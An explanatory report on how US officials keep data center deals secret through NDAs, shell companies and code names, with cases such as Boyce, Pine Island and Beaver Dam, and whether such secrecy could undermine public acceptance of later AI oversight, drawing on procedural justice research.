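# Secrecy in AI data center decisions and public trust in later AI oversight

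## The claim and the terms it depends on

Data centers are buildings full of computers that store data or train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. In the United States, developers often settle the site, the power supply and the tax terms with officials before residents hear of the project. That practice has angered people in many towns. It may also matter beyond those towns, because governments may later ask the same public to accept rules meant to keep AI safe.

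In December 2024, members of Louisiana's economic development agency signed nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) with Applied Digital, a Dallas company planning a data center near Boyce, a town of about 1,000 people. NDAs are contracts that bind the signer to keep stated information secret. The local board that negotiated the deal signed its own NDAs in January 2026. It approved the project on April 23 in a public meeting with little discussion, and the state announced it in May. According to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026), officials and company representatives told residents at a June town hall that an outside study had found negligible environmental impact, then acknowledged that they would not release the study. People booed, and one resident later said, "The information should have been available before decisions were made,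 not after."

The claim is that episodes like this reduce the trust that AI oversight will need later. By this reasoning, people who discover that officials kept a large project from them stop believing officials, and they still don't believe them when an agency announces that it has tested an AI model and found it safe to release. The Boyce study makes the worry easy to understand, because an outside expert reported a reassuring result that the public had to take on trust. The same could easily happen with a safety test of an AI model.

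Nobody seems to have made exactly this claim. Several writers come close, though none of them measured anyone's trust. The closest is *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB). It treats the fights over data centers and the unease about advanced AI as one failure of governance at two levels, and argues that trust built through real local participation strengthens the legitimacy that international AI standards require. In *Data Centres Need a Social License to Operate*, Verhulst and Chwalisz (2026) argue that when a project has permits but lacks local consent, people lose trust in the institutions that approved it as well as in the company, but they make no prediction about later AI rules. Kassir (2026), in the Caltech policy report *A Question of Fit*, blames NDAs, opaque ownership and rushed approvals for much of the suspicion that developers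 now meet. In *Why AI and data centre growth risks stalling without a social licence*, Oleszczuk and Greene-Dewasmes warn that losing public approval will hold back AI's growth, which is a separate concern from how AI is regulated.

### Data centers and who decides on them

*Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a report for the US Congress, defines a data center as a facility that houses servers, storage devices and network equipment. The industry calls a data center "hyperscale" if it has at least 5,000 servers and covers at least 10,000 square feet, though some cover a million. Roughly half the electricity runs the computing equipment and about 40% cools it. US data centers used about 4.7% of the country's electricity in 2024, and a Department of Energy study projects that they will use between 9.5% and 15.3% by 2030. Wiseman (2026), in a guide from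 Penn State, cites a Pew Research Center estimate that more than 1,500 new data centers were in some stage of development in April 2026. About two thirds of planned data centers are in rural areas.

No single person or body decides whether a data center gets built. Landowners often decide first. In Mason County, Kentucky, 20 residents received offers well above market value for their land, and 18 signed contracts to sell to an unnamed company if the project went ahead, according to *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025). One family, whose contract was for $60,000 an acre, learned from neighbors that the land was for a data center.

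The developer picks the site and, in Boyce, also required the NDAs. The town or county controls whether and where the company may build, mostly through zoning, the local rules on what may be built on which land. Kassir explains that if the zoning already allows such a building, the project goes ahead "by right", and officials may have little power to refuse it or attach conditions. An electric utility usually supplies the power, and a state regulator must approve the utility's rates. The state can offer tax breaks, as Louisiana did. It also decides how much control local governments have. West Virginia, for example, has taken away their control over data centers that the state certifies as "high impact".

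The public has a say in some approvals but not others. According to the Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026), a developer who needs a rezoning faces a public hearing, while one whose project fits the existing rules generally does not. A draft air permit gets at least 30 days of public comment. The state's law on very large power contracts requires no notice or comment period for the individual project. So residents may have no say even where nobody has signed an NDA. "The people who decided" also refers to several bodies, some of which an angry resident may never have heard of.

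### What AI oversight would look like

AI oversight means public rules and bodies that test, inspect, license or restrict advanced AI systems and their developers. A government might make developers disclose a model's risks before they release it, or submit to independent audits; IHRB calls for both. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses having inspectors visit data centers and track the computing done there. Governments can also give direct orders. Andy Masley, a blogger who writes about data centers and worries about AI risk, mentions that the US government told the AI developer Anthropic to cut off access to two models, Fable and Mythos, over their cybersecurity capabilities.

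Limits on a data center's noise or water use differ from AI oversight, as does a moratorium (a temporary legal halt on new projects or permits), because they restrict buildings regardless of which models run inside. The distinction is not perfectly clear, however. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a proposed framework for AI governance, treats the local approval of an AI data center as a case of AI governance, and points out that a state may collect data on a center's consumption while residents still have nowhere to complain.

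AI oversight that includes inspecting data centers would have to deal with secrecy at those sites. *Mechanisms to Verify* warns that inspections get harder when a data center sits on a military base, because sensitive information might leak. Commercial sites have secrets too. An inspector would probably have to keep much of what she saw confidential and publish little more than a verdict, which would be useful only to people who trust her.

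### Trust, legitimacy and fairness

Institutional trust is the expectation that an institution will act competently and in the public's interest even when no one is watching it. Trustworthiness is whether the institution deserves that expectation. If the Boyce board struck a bad bargain behind closed doors, residents who now trust it less have learned something true, and it would be wrong to talk them out of it. But the board may have bargained well and kept quiet for an ordinary reason, in which case residents have read too much into its silence. Applied Digital's chief executive says the main reason for the secrecy is securities law, because the company's shares trade publicly and an NDA keeps local officials from accidentally breaking insider-trading rules.

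Legitimacy is the belief that an authority has the right to decide and that people ought to obey it. Someone can think a council's decision is foolish and still accept that the council had the right to make it. Verhulst and Chwalisz's main point is that legitimacy also differs from legality. The director of the Boyce board told a reporter, "NDAs are not illegal, OK?" The statement was true, but it did not answer the complaint.

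Procedural justice is the fairness of how officials reach a decision, as distinct from the fairness of the result. An important part of it is voice, the chance to give officials one's view before they decide. Outcome favorability is how closely the decision matches what a person wanted. Researchers who ask about fairness after a decision have trouble separating procedural justice from outcome favorability, because people may call the process unfair only because they lost.

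### Wanting rules, accepting them, obeying them

"Support for AI regulation" can mean at least three things. Demand for regulation is wanting government to regulate more, whatever one thinks of the regulator. Acceptance is being willing to live with a particular rule and its burdens. Compliance is doing what the rule requires.

Secrecy could raise demand for AI oversight while lowering acceptance of a specific proposal. A resident might leave the Boyce town hall convinced that technology companies and officials make deals behind people's backs. If a pollster then asks her whether government should be stricter with AI companies, she may well say yes, and more firmly than she would have a year earlier. But if the state proposes an agency that will test AI models, keep the details confidential and cost taxpayers some money, she may oppose it because she expects its staff to sign NDAs as well.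 A poll that asked only the general question would not measure this drop in acceptance.

The claim about secrecy is mostly about public acceptance rather than compliance, because the forms of oversight described above bind developers. Ordinary citizens have no way to disobey a rule on testing models before release, though they can vote, attend hearings, and tolerate or fight the costs. Their compliance would matter if oversight reached users, for example through identity checks before anyone could use a powerful model. Public acceptance may also affect how developers behave, since a company has less to fear from defying an agency that few voters would defend.

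### The four links

For the claim to hold, four things have to be true in a row:

1. Concealment lowers the perceived fairness of the decision.
2. Unfairness lowers trust in those who decided.
3. That distrust spreads to other institutions.
4. Distrust lowers acceptance of later AI rules.

Each could fail on its own, and for each it is possible to say what failure would look like.

**From concealment to unfairness.** This link fails if two groups read about the same project with the same result, only one learns that officials kept it quiet, and both rate the process equally fair. *The Resilient Effect of Process on Perceived Fairness and Legitimacy* (Hankinson 2025) reports experiments close to this on wind turbines. State control and limited public input lowered perceived fairness and legitimacy, whether or not people knew the outcome, but the effect on legitimacy was only about half that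 of getting the outcome they preferred. A rougher comparison comes from West Feliciana Parish, near Boyce, which used no NDAs for its own data center and posted the full deal online. Residents there still worry about water, power, noise and tax incentives, but those worries don't show whether openness made the process seem fairer, which is what matters for this link.

**From unfairness to distrust.** Distrust may lead people to see a process as unfair, rather than the reverse. Someone who already distrusts officials will see an NDA as proof that the decision was rigged, while a more trusting neighbor will see routine business. The think tank Third Way concluded in *What's in it for me?*, a focus group with 100 US swing voters in June 2026, that opposition to data centers owed more to anger and distrust toward large corporations and government than to feelings about AI. Peeroo and Wolf (2026),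 in *Responsible Data-Centre Siting*, report that 62% of 204 adults in Potters Bar, England, opposed a planned data center and 80% felt that decision-makers and developers gave their views little or no consideration. Those figures are consistent with either order, and neither a focus group nor a single survey can settle which came first. Evidence against the link would be a record showing that trust was already as low before the project became public as it was afterward.

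The claim depends on what researchers would call trust spillover, in which one institution's conduct changes people's trust in another. The claim fails if residents of a town with a secret deal trust a national AI regulator as much as similar people elsewhere do, or more. Higher trust in another institution is plausible. In August 2026, Pennsylvania's governor banned the agencies under him from using NDAs on data center projects, and a resident furious with her township could reasonably have thought better of the state as a result.

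Masley doubts that the anger has much to do with AI. He notes that when a poll let opponents explain themselves in their own words, very few wrote anything resembling a concern about AI safety. But the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia, includes a randomized experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. Its results suggest that people asked about a data center judge the whole AI industry. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) likewise treats the land-use fights as a proxy for anxiety about AI. The claim, however, requires feelings about a data center, or about the officials who approved it, to affect how people see the institutions that oversee AI, and both accounts describe influence in the other direction, from AI to the data center.

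**From distrust to rejecting rules.** It is unclear whether distrust makes people more or less likely to reject AI rules. People who distrust companies and officials might accept a strict rule more readily because they think somebody has to watch those in power, which would reverse the claim. AI rules could also lose support without any distrust of regulators. Masley worries, though he says he is very unsure, that voters may come to see a data center moratorium as the tough position on AI and think it is enough, which would make them less interested in regulating the models themselves. A researcher who saw support for model regulation fall after a data center fight would need to rule out this explanation before blaming secrecy.

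Effects also shrink as they pass down a chain, so all four links could be real and the total effect still too small to matter. As a made-up illustration, suppose each link passes on 0.3 of the change that reaches it, with everything measured in standard deviations, the usual unit for how much people differ from one another. One unit of extra concealment would then lower acceptance by 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.008 units, and a survey would need over 100,000 people to detect that reliably. The links might be much stronger in a place like Boyce, and secrecy might affect acceptance more directly.

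A brief search turned up no study that tests the whole chain from secrecy in data center decisions to public trust in later AI oversight. Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) write in *The Infrastructure Divide* that research on public opinion toward data centers "remains limited". The experiments so far address other questions or only part of this one. For instance, Heering and Voeten (2025), in *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*, found that Germans strongly prefer data centers run by German or European firms to those run by American or Chinese ones. This effect was large even compared with that of a substantial rise in electricity prices. For a full test, researchers would have to measure people's trust before a project became public and again afterward, in towns where officials kept it secret and in similar towns where they did not. Some time later,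 they would have to ask the same people about a specific AI rule, with its costs spelled out.

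## How data center decisions are kept from the public

Officials tend to reveal a data center in stages while they are making decisions about it. Residents may first hear that a large project is coming, then that it is a data center, and much later which company will use it or how much water and power it will need. Researchers therefore could not easily sort towns into secret and open ones.

### From site search to public hearing

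A project usually starts with a company comparing sites in several places. Residents could influence almost anything at this stage because nothing is settled, but only the company, its consultants and a few economic development officials know about the project. In March 2025, Minnesota's economic development agency arranged a private meeting about a possible data center in the small city of Pine Island and invited one technology company, Google. The agency took almost four months to answer the records request that revealed the meeting, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Secrecy surrounds possible plans for gigantic data center in southeastern Minnesota* (2025).

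The company then secures land, often through conditional contracts like those in Mason County, Kentucky. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* reports that a man who would not give his name offered Timothy Grosser $10 million for his 250-acre farm there. Grosser refused to sign an NDA that would have let him learn a little more, though not the buyer's name. Five months later, local officials said publicly that a developer was considering the county for a data center. Once enough owners have signed contracts, the location is more or less fixed. The county's development director said the developer could build around Grosser. His neighbors could still fight the zoning.

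Officials often sign NDAs before the company tells them much. Wisconsin Watch's *At least 4 Wisconsin communities signed secrecy deals for billion-dollar data centers* reports on Beaver Dam, a city of 16,000 where Meta is building a $1 billion data center. The city's development corporation signed an NDA on December 1, 2023, with Balloonist LLC, a shell company whose name did not reveal Meta's involvement. Officials in Menomonie, on the other side of the state, signed an NDA with Balloonist two months later.

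Code names also hide which company is behind a project. For more than a year, officials in Rosemount, Minnesota, called another Meta data center "Project Bigfoot". Meta worked through a front company there, and one of its representatives emailed the state university as "Ken Confidential", according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *NDAs, code names and shell companies* (2025). A resident could have read every council agenda, or searched the city's records for "Meta", without finding out that the company was involved.

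The deals on taxes, power and water that follow can also be kept from the public. In July 2024, Beaver Dam's council voted 12–0 for an agreement with a second shell company. In November it created a tax incremental finance district, which uses the growth in property taxes from a development to pay some of the development's costs. No agenda or minutes from either meeting mentioned a data center. Officials in Becker, Minnesota, were preparing a subsidy package for Google nearly three months before most Minnesotans knew of the company's interest, according to Kaszuba's *After obtaining a non-disclosure agreement, Google comes to Minnesota*. PBS reports that the utility Minnesota Power signed an NDA with Google over a project in Hermantown, near Duluth.

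As more officials learn of a project, developers may brief them separately. The Frontier, an Oklahoma news outlet, found from officials' emails that developers in Claremore and Coweta briefed members of public bodies one or two at a time, because a quorum would have triggered the state's open-meetings law. In May 2025, Claremore's council approved a power agreement for the data center planned there, but residents didn't learn of the project until December. By the time residents learn of a project, the important financial terms may be in signed contracts that a later council would find hard to undo.

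The public normally gets a say in zoning, but officials have sometimes made land-use decisions before telling the public what the land was for. Rosemount rezoned the site of Project Bigfoot without disclosing that it was for a data center. Two months after Menomonie's NDA, its council defined "warehousing" in the land-use rules to include data centers, which helped clear the way for one. The council reversed this in January 2026. Sand Springs, Oklahoma, annexed 827 acres in June 2025 at the owners' request, and a man who lives nearby found out the next day. The city manager says the city knew of no definite plans then, although a developer had said it hoped to attract a data center.

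Beaver Dam's development corporation announced a "potential data center project" in February 2025, 14 months after it signed the NDA. Meta confirmed its role that December.

Even the public hearing may take place before the data center's user is named. In Indianapolis, a hearing examiner recommended rezoning more than 460 acres while the company was still anonymous, according to Mirror Indy. In Limerick Township, Pennsylvania, the project's lawyer told officials he was "not at liberty to disclose" who might use the site. *Data center developers are pushing Pa. government officials to sign secrecy agreements* (Huangpu, 2026) reports that he also said several companies were interested and the developer would partner with one after approval. The user is therefore sometimes unnamed because none has been chosen yet.

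Residents at a hearing can still get changes to the design. Google says it reduced noise, light and water use at Sand Springs after complaints. Residents can also stop a project if it still needs a vote. Officials in Montour County, Pennsylvania, have repeatedly refused to rezone land for a data center, and the developer in Coweta gave up after the planning commission voted against its plan. But a project that existing zoning already allows by right may never reach a hearing.

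### What the agreements forbid

Most of the NDAs that Huangpu obtained in Pennsylvania forbid officials to share "confidential" or "proprietary" information without saying what that includes. An official who isn't sure whether a fact is covered has good reason to keep quiet about it. Amazon's agreement with the state's economic development secretary covers anything marked confidential and anything that "reasonably should be considered as confidential". Its agreements with Stafford County, Virginia, use nearly the same words. Uphaus reports in *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies* that the NDAs in that part of Virginia often cover a project's size and its demand for energy and water, and sometimes the company's name.

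Some agreements also require the talks themselves to be kept secret. Beaver Dam's NDA barred the development corporation from disclosing "the existence of the project". Coweta's city manager signed one in May 2024 that required her to keep even the NDA secret. An official bound by such a clause can't safely tell a resident "I'm not allowed to discuss it", and the resident doesn't know there is a contract to ask for.

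Many of the NDAs that NBC News obtained require the local government to disclose as little as the law allows. They also require it to warn the company about public records requests, so that the company can try to block the release.

Much of what these agreements require might not hold up in court. Some let the company sue, occasionally in another state, and others contain no penalty. Reginald Armor, an assistant district attorney in Wagoner County, Oklahoma, reviewed the form that Coweta's officials had signed. He concluded that it was written for private businesses, conflicted with the state's open-records and open-meetings laws, and was probably unenforceable. Nobody in the county government signed it after that. A contract law professor told The Frontier that officials would also have a strong free-speech defense.

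An NDA can keep an official quiet even if it has little legal force. Larry Padora, who chairs the commissioners of Schuylkill County, Pennsylvania, signed one after the county's lawyer said it couldn't be enforced. He says it didn't change how he dealt with constituents, but he did not reveal that the company was Amazon until after the announcement.

Officials can also mislead the public about matters their NDAs let them discuss. A commissioner in Calvert County, Maryland, signed a confidentiality agreement about data center development in August 2024 and an NDA with a company called Rowan Green Data in March 2025. That December, a state legislator asked whether the county had an NDA with a data center, and the commissioner replied that the NDA was not with a data center. According to The BayNet's *In The Data Center Boom, Secrecy Poses The Greatest Threat*, neither agreement barred him from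 disclosing its existence. County staff also distinguish a "proposal", which starts a formal review, from a "concept" or a "presentation", which does not, so the county could accurately say it had no data center proposal while companies were presenting their ideas to the commissioners.

### Pine Island, Minnesota

Officials in Pine Island knew that a data center was possible at least 14 months before the first public notice. Residents learned that the company was Google about two years after those first talks, though officials may not have known the name all that time.

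Goodhue County District Court's *Order and Memorandum Granting Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) sets out most of the dates. The city was discussing a possible data center by January 2024. On November 15, 2024, the city administrator, Elizabeth Howard, signed a nondisclosure agreement with Ryan Companies, a developer acting for an unnamed client that also had the right to enforce the agreement. In February 2025, Ryan sent the city talking points that described the project as a campus for "a single client", a Fortune 200 company.

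The public notice for the 482-acre Pine Island site, issued on March 18, 2025, described two possibilities, a data center alone or a data center with light industry. The council approved the final environmental review in September, which still described the tenants as yet to be identified. On February 24, 2026, the city announced in a press release that Google would be the first tenant (City of Pine Island, 2026).

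Howard told the Star Tribune in July 2025 that "We really have no idea" whether Google was involved. Aubree Derksen, a resident, later told state legislators that court documents showed Google had been the user since November 2024, and that the city and the developer had repeatedly denied having a user. The court's order partly supports her account by showing that the city knew early on about a single client, but it doesn't establish when anyone at the city learned the client's name.

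Minnesota requires extra steps when this type of environmental review covers a large, specific project. The Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy, a nonprofit, sued in October 2025, arguing that the city had presented a specific project as a general plan. The group had evidence that the client, under the alias "Skyway", had approved the draft review before the public could comment on it. In May 2026, Judge Patrick Biren blocked construction without deciding the case. He found that the group might win, and he observed that most or all of the evidence for a specific project had come from the group's records request. The city had withheld documents linked in its emails, arguing that it did not have to release them because a consultant working with the developer stored them.

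The two sides settled in October 2026. Google and Ryan must now give state regulators a detailed analysis of water and energy use, and the public will be able to comment on their plan to limit the effects. Construction can't begin until both the city and the state approve that plan, according to MPR News' *Proposed Google data center in Pine Island to undergo new environmental review* (2026). Residents got more information and another chance to comment, but the city's earlier approvals remain in force and the council does not have to vote on them again.

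### How water and power figures stay secret

Open-records laws generally presume that government documents are public, but they make exceptions, including to protect trade secrets (information that is valuable to a business because its rivals don't have it) and economic development. Kentucky exempts records about where a business might locate if its interest isn't yet public. Officials used this exemption to deny a Mason County resident the impact studies and contracts for the project across the road. Orange County, Virginia, at first cited an exemption for proprietary records to withhold its nondisclosure agreements, according to SWVA Today.

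The Dalles, a small Oregon city where Google has long run data centers, went to court to keep the company's water use secret. In 2021, while the city was negotiating to supply water for more data centers, The Oregonian/OregonLive asked how much Google already used. The city refused to answer, saying the figure was a trade secret. When the county's district attorney ordered the city to release the records, it sued the newspaper to prevent their release. The council approved the water deal that November with the figures still secret. In December 2022 the city dropped the case and released them. Google had used about 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of all the water used in the city and nearly three times as much as five years before.

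In September 2025, the Western Virginia Water Authority approved two agreements to supply water to a Google site in Botetourt County, Virginia. When a local news outlet, the Roanoke Rambler, asked for the contracts, the authority blacked out the amounts of water, as WVTF's *Data center water fight spotlights non-disclosure agreements* (2026) reports. The authority released the figures after months of dispute and thousands of dollars in legal bills, according to a report carried by the Virginia Coalition for Open Government.

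Uruguay's environment ministry treated the planned water use of a Google data center near Montevideo as confidential until Daniel Pena, a university researcher, sued the ministry and won. In 2023, during a severe drought, Uruguayans learned that the plan called for 7.6 million liters of water a day. The design could still change at that point, and Google later switched it to air cooling. In The Dalles, residents did not get the water figure until 13 months after the council had voted.

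### How common the secrecy is

The most thorough count comes from Virginia, where University of Mary Washington sociologist Eric Bonds and student Viktor Newby sent records requests to every locality with an existing or proposed data center. They found at least one NDA in 25 of 31 localities, according to the university's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*. AI Now Institute's *NDAs* dates their Virginia Mercury article to April 2025.

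Some news reports give this as 25 of 31 projects, which would be a different finding, because a county with one NDA may have handled other projects openly. An NDA may also cover a project that was never built, like one Amazon discussed with Fredericksburg in 2018, and Amazon may have signed some of its NDAs for warehouses. But Bonds thinks the count is too low, because some localities may define their agreements in ways that avoid disclosure.

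| Place | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Bonds and Newby sent records requests to every locality with a data center or a proposal | 25 of 31 localities had at least one NDA |
| Minnesota | Minnesota Star Tribune asked every city with a known proposal | 8 of 12 cities had signed one |
| Wisconsin | Wisconsin Watch investigated the seven largest pending projects | Local officials signed NDAs for 4 |
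| 14 states | NBC News reviewed more than 30 proposals | Officials signed NDAs and dealt with apparent shell companies in a majority |
| Oklahoma | The Frontier examined agreements and emails | Officials in at least six cities had signed |
| Pennsylvania | Huangpu reports on records requests | At least eight NDAs |
| Louisiana | Reporters filed records requests, as Michigan Public reports | At least 54 NDAs since early 2024, for projects of all kinds |

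The Oklahoma, Pennsylvania and Louisiana counts have no denominator, so they don't show what share of projects involve NDAs. Reporters also tend to investigate places where people are already angry, which may inflate the other figures. Even so, the figures for Virginia, Minnesota and Wisconsin are all above half, though the units differ. None of the counts compares data centers with other large projects. Officials in several states say they sign NDAs with all sorts of businesses, and Louisiana's count of 54 suggests they do.

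Whether a community signed an NDA is also a rough measure of secrecy. Janesville, one of the four Wisconsin communities, signed its agreement two months after telling the public about a possible data center. DeForest never signed one, but its staff were discussing strategy with the developer seven months before the village announced anything. For a study of secrecy and trust, it would be better to measure the time between officials' first talks and the first public notice, and to record which facts were still undisclosed when officials voted.

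### The case for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to want secrecy, starting with the price of land. Once a seller knows who is buying, "the price goes up exponentially", a data center director at Visa said in Bisnow's *Tech Giants Have Long Kept Data Center Deals Secret*. The risk is greatest for a company that needs many adjoining parcels, because the last owner to sell can hold out for a very high price. The money a developer saves through secrecy would otherwise have gone to the landowners, many of whom are local residents.

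Companies also compete for sites. If a rival hears that a company is considering a promising site, it can bid for the land or learn where and how fast the company plans to expand. Many projects that companies explore are never built. Tommy Natelli Jr., whose company explored a data center in Calvert County, doesn't want people discussing a location "before we even know if a project is feasible". If officials announced every inquiry, they would alarm people near sites where nothing will be built.

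Towns and states also compete for data centers, and their officials fear that a company will go elsewhere if they refuse to sign an NDA. Louisiana's economic development secretary argues that NDAs bring more people into the talks, because companies share more with officials who have promised confidentiality. A case in Montour County gives this argument some support. A township supervisor there refused to sign, never got his meeting with the developer, and found out months later that it was planning a data center. But refusing doesn't always end the talks. Chaska, Minnesota, refused to sign an NDA with the developer CloudHQ, which continued negotiating and has preliminary approval for a data center of 1.5 million square feet. Microsoft has promised to stop using NDAs with local governments, but Google, Amazon and Meta declined to make the same promise.

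Applied Digital cited securities law as the reason for the NDAs in Boyce. This is a real concern for a company whose share price might jump on news of a single site. It is probably a weaker reason for Google or Meta, since one more data center is unlikely to move their shares much. Either kind of company can resolve the concern by announcing the project to everyone at once.

Google and other large operators say that NDAs also protect their building designs, new technologies and network plans. The industry has traditionally valued "security through obscurity", which assumes that attackers can't easily target what they can't find. These are sensible reasons to keep floor plans and security systems confidential, perhaps permanently. They are less convincing reasons to keep the location of a million-square-foot building secret, because a building that size is hard to hide.

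Finally, developers and officials argue that early secrecy does little harm because a public process comes later. TJ Ciccone, a vice president at Oracle, says that almost every new data center goes through one, and that it brings out all the relevant information "NDA or not". Calvert County's administrator likewise says that its agreements covered only the stage before an application, after which the public has many chances to speak. If that is how it works, residents lose some time to organize but keep their say. It works only if they learn the important facts before a vote that could still stop the project. In Hermantown, the company's name and the data center's power and water needs were still secret when the project reached the permitting stage, according to Minnesota Reformer's *Want an AI data center in your city?*

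Few of the reasons for secrecy justify hiding how much water and power a data center will use. Concerns about land prices and competition for sites do at first, because a request for an enormous amount of electricity would reveal the project, but they no longer apply once the company controls the land and the location is public. The securities problem ends when the project is announced. Physical security is a reason to hide where the cables and pipes run, but it has little to do with yearly water and power use.

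Trade secrecy could last longer, because a competitor who knew a site's power and water use might be able to estimate how much computing it does and how efficiently it is cooled. Still, some developers and officials evidently consider that risk acceptable. The developer Oppidan has released energy and water estimates for several Minnesota projects, and West Feliciana Parish has put its power and water agreements online. Even Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group that warns against a blanket ban on NDAs, has suggested limiting how long they last or which topics they cover.

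## How being shut out of a decision affects willingness to accept it

When officials sign an NDA about a data center, residents can't object while they might still change the plan, and they later learn that officials kept the project from them. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people mind the loss of influence or the lack of respect. This matters for data centers because a late public hearing can show residents some respect but can't restore much of their influence.

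### Why people want a say

The older explanation is that people want some control over the outcome. In *Procedural Justice* (1975), the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker studied how people judge ways of settling disputes. *Procedural justice and forensic mental health* describes one of their early studies, in which people in a mock dispute said that fairness depended on control over both the process and the outcome. Thibaut and Walker reasoned that people who hand a decision to a judge still want to present their own case because doing so lets them influence the verdict.

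E. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler offered a different explanation in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988). They argued that people take the way an authority treats them as a sign of their standing in the group. On their account, a resident who gets a hearing concludes that officials regard her as a full member of the town, even if she loses.

Both explanations predict that people will dislike having no hearing, but they differ about a hearing held after the decision. If people want control, such a hearing is worthless to them because nothing they say can change the result. If they care about standing, it should still help somewhat, as long as officials seem to be listening. The standing explanation also predicts that secrecy can offend people who don't object to the data center and would never have gone to a hearing.

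Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested the two accounts in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). They had university students draw up class schedules, and an experimenter set a goal for how many each student should finish. Some students gave their opinion of the goal before the experimenter set it. Others gave it only after the goal was final, and the rest had no chance to comment. The researchers also gave some students relevant information about the task, others irrelevant information, and the rest none. The students then rated how fair the procedure was and how much control they had.

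Students who spoke before the decision rated the procedure fairest, followed by those who spoke afterward and then those who had no say. Feelings of control explained only part of the benefit of speaking, so speaking seems to matter for other reasons too. Relevant information also made the procedure seem fairer, but irrelevant information did not.

If the same holds for data centers, a hearing after the deal is better than none and worse than an early one. But the students who spoke late knew that the goal was already final. Residents may go to a hearing on a data center believing that nothing has been decided, and learn afterward that the town had already signed the tax and power agreements. The experiment didn't test such a misleading hearing, which could easily do more harm than no hearing. The students also had much less at stake than someone who will live beside the building for decades.

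Later studies haven't settled which account matters more. *Self Appraisal 'Voice' and Perceptions of Justice* (2003) describes two experiments in which people appraised their own written work after learning how much their appraisal might influence the evaluation. The more they appreciated having a say, the fairer they thought the process, which fits the standing account. In experiments on policing, Posch's *Procedural justice theory and the black box of causality* found that fair treatment made the police and the law seem more legitimate by giving people a sense of personal power. Social identity did not explain the effect, so this result is closer to the control account.

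In a survey experiment and a case study, Esaiasson and coauthors found that politicians gained more acceptance for a decision by listening and explaining than by following majority opinion, as long as citizens believed the politicians had paid attention. People who disliked the decision rarely believed this, so even a well-run council hearing may not win over a project's opponents.

### Leventhal's six rules

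People want more from a procedure than a chance to speak. *The Effects of Organizational Justice on Positive Organizational Behavior* lists six rules of fair procedure that the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed in 1980. Under these rules, a procedure should suppress bias, treat people consistently, rely on accurate information, allow for correction, represent the concerns of everyone affected and meet prevailing moral standards.

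*Aircraft Noise Distribution as a Fairness Dilemma* is a review that applies these rules to decisions about airport noise. It cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier studies) which found that the rules together predicted people's sense of fairness better than control over the process did alone. A siting process run under an NDA does badly on some of the rules and passably on others.

A secret decision process does worst on representation, a rule that the aircraft noise review applies to every phase of a decision, including the early ones. Officials in Beaver Dam and Rosemount formally represented their residents, but they couldn't ask residents what they wanted without revealing the project. A hearing near the end gives residents a voice in only the last phase.

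Secret decisions are also hard to correct, because residents can't challenge a decision they haven't heard of, and signed contracts are hard to undo. Some residents have still succeeded. Menomonie's council reversed its own zoning change, and a lawsuit led to a new environmental analysis in Pine Island. It is less clear how much such second chances increase public acceptance. De Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson (2022), in *It's Not Over When It's Over*, point out that researchers have mostly studied the arrangements that lead up to a decision.

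The rule against bias is harder to apply. A council that wants a data center's tax revenue isn't improperly biased, since raising revenue is part of its job. But many NDAs require officials to help the developer limit what the public learns, which conflicts with what residents expect of a neutral judge.

Secrecy may give officials more accurate information because companies tell them more, as Louisiana's economic development secretary argues, but few outsiders can check that information. For example, a farmer who knows how his well performs in a dry August can't correct a consultant's estimate if he never sees it.

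Consistency is the easiest rule to meet. A town that signs the same kind of NDA with every large employer treats companies alike, though it still treats the developer and the neighbors very differently.

Most people accept some confidentiality in business, so an NDA alone may not breach moral standards, but misleading people does. The Calvert County commissioner who said that his NDA was not with a data center went beyond what his agreements required.

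A late public hearing therefore deals with only part of the problem. Officials could probably make the process fairer by holding the hearing before they sign the main contracts, because residents could then still get a bad plan changed.

### Tyler's study in Chicago

Secrecy can affect AI oversight only if an unfair procedure changes how people see authorities afterward. The best-known evidence that unfair procedures can do this is in Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), which followed Chicago residents and their dealings with the police and courts. According to Hamilton's review of the book, *Understanding Legal Compliance* (1991), interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,575 residents in the spring of 1984, spoke to each for about 25 minutes, and interviewed 804 of them again a year later.

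To study the effect of personal experience, Tyler used only people who had dealt with the police or a court and had something at stake, 652 in the first round and 291 in the second. Because he had interviewed the same people twice, he could compare their views of the authorities before and after an encounter. Researchers can't ethically assign people to bad treatment by the police, or towns to secret data centers, so a panel like this one is often the best available design for studying either.

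Tyler found that people who thought the authorities had followed fair procedures were more likely to see them as legitimate, and people who saw them as legitimate reported obeying the law more. People judged whether a procedure was fair mostly by things other than whether they won, including whether they had a chance to express themselves. In *Obeying the Law in America*, Tyler writes that personal morality influenced compliance most, followed by legitimacy. Both mattered independently of how likely people thought they were to be caught and punished.

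These results suggest that authorities who act fairly build support that lasts through unpopular decisions. The claim about data center secrecy is the reverse, that officials who keep decisions secret lose support that a later AI regulator will need.

Hamilton found the argument powerful but cautioned that several causal models can fit the same interviews, and that the panel results, which rest on the smallest samples, most needed replication. She also doubted that fair procedures would satisfy people who lack necessities, writing that citizens who are too short of potatoes may not be content with free speech about potatoes. Similarly, a hearing may not satisfy residents who fear for their water supply.

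### The effect of losing

Tyler's respondents were mostly judging how officials had treated them personally. A council that approves a data center makes one decision for a whole town, and procedure may matter less in that case. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, accept that people care about fair procedures but argue that governments can do little to make people accept an unwelcome policy by improving how they decide it.

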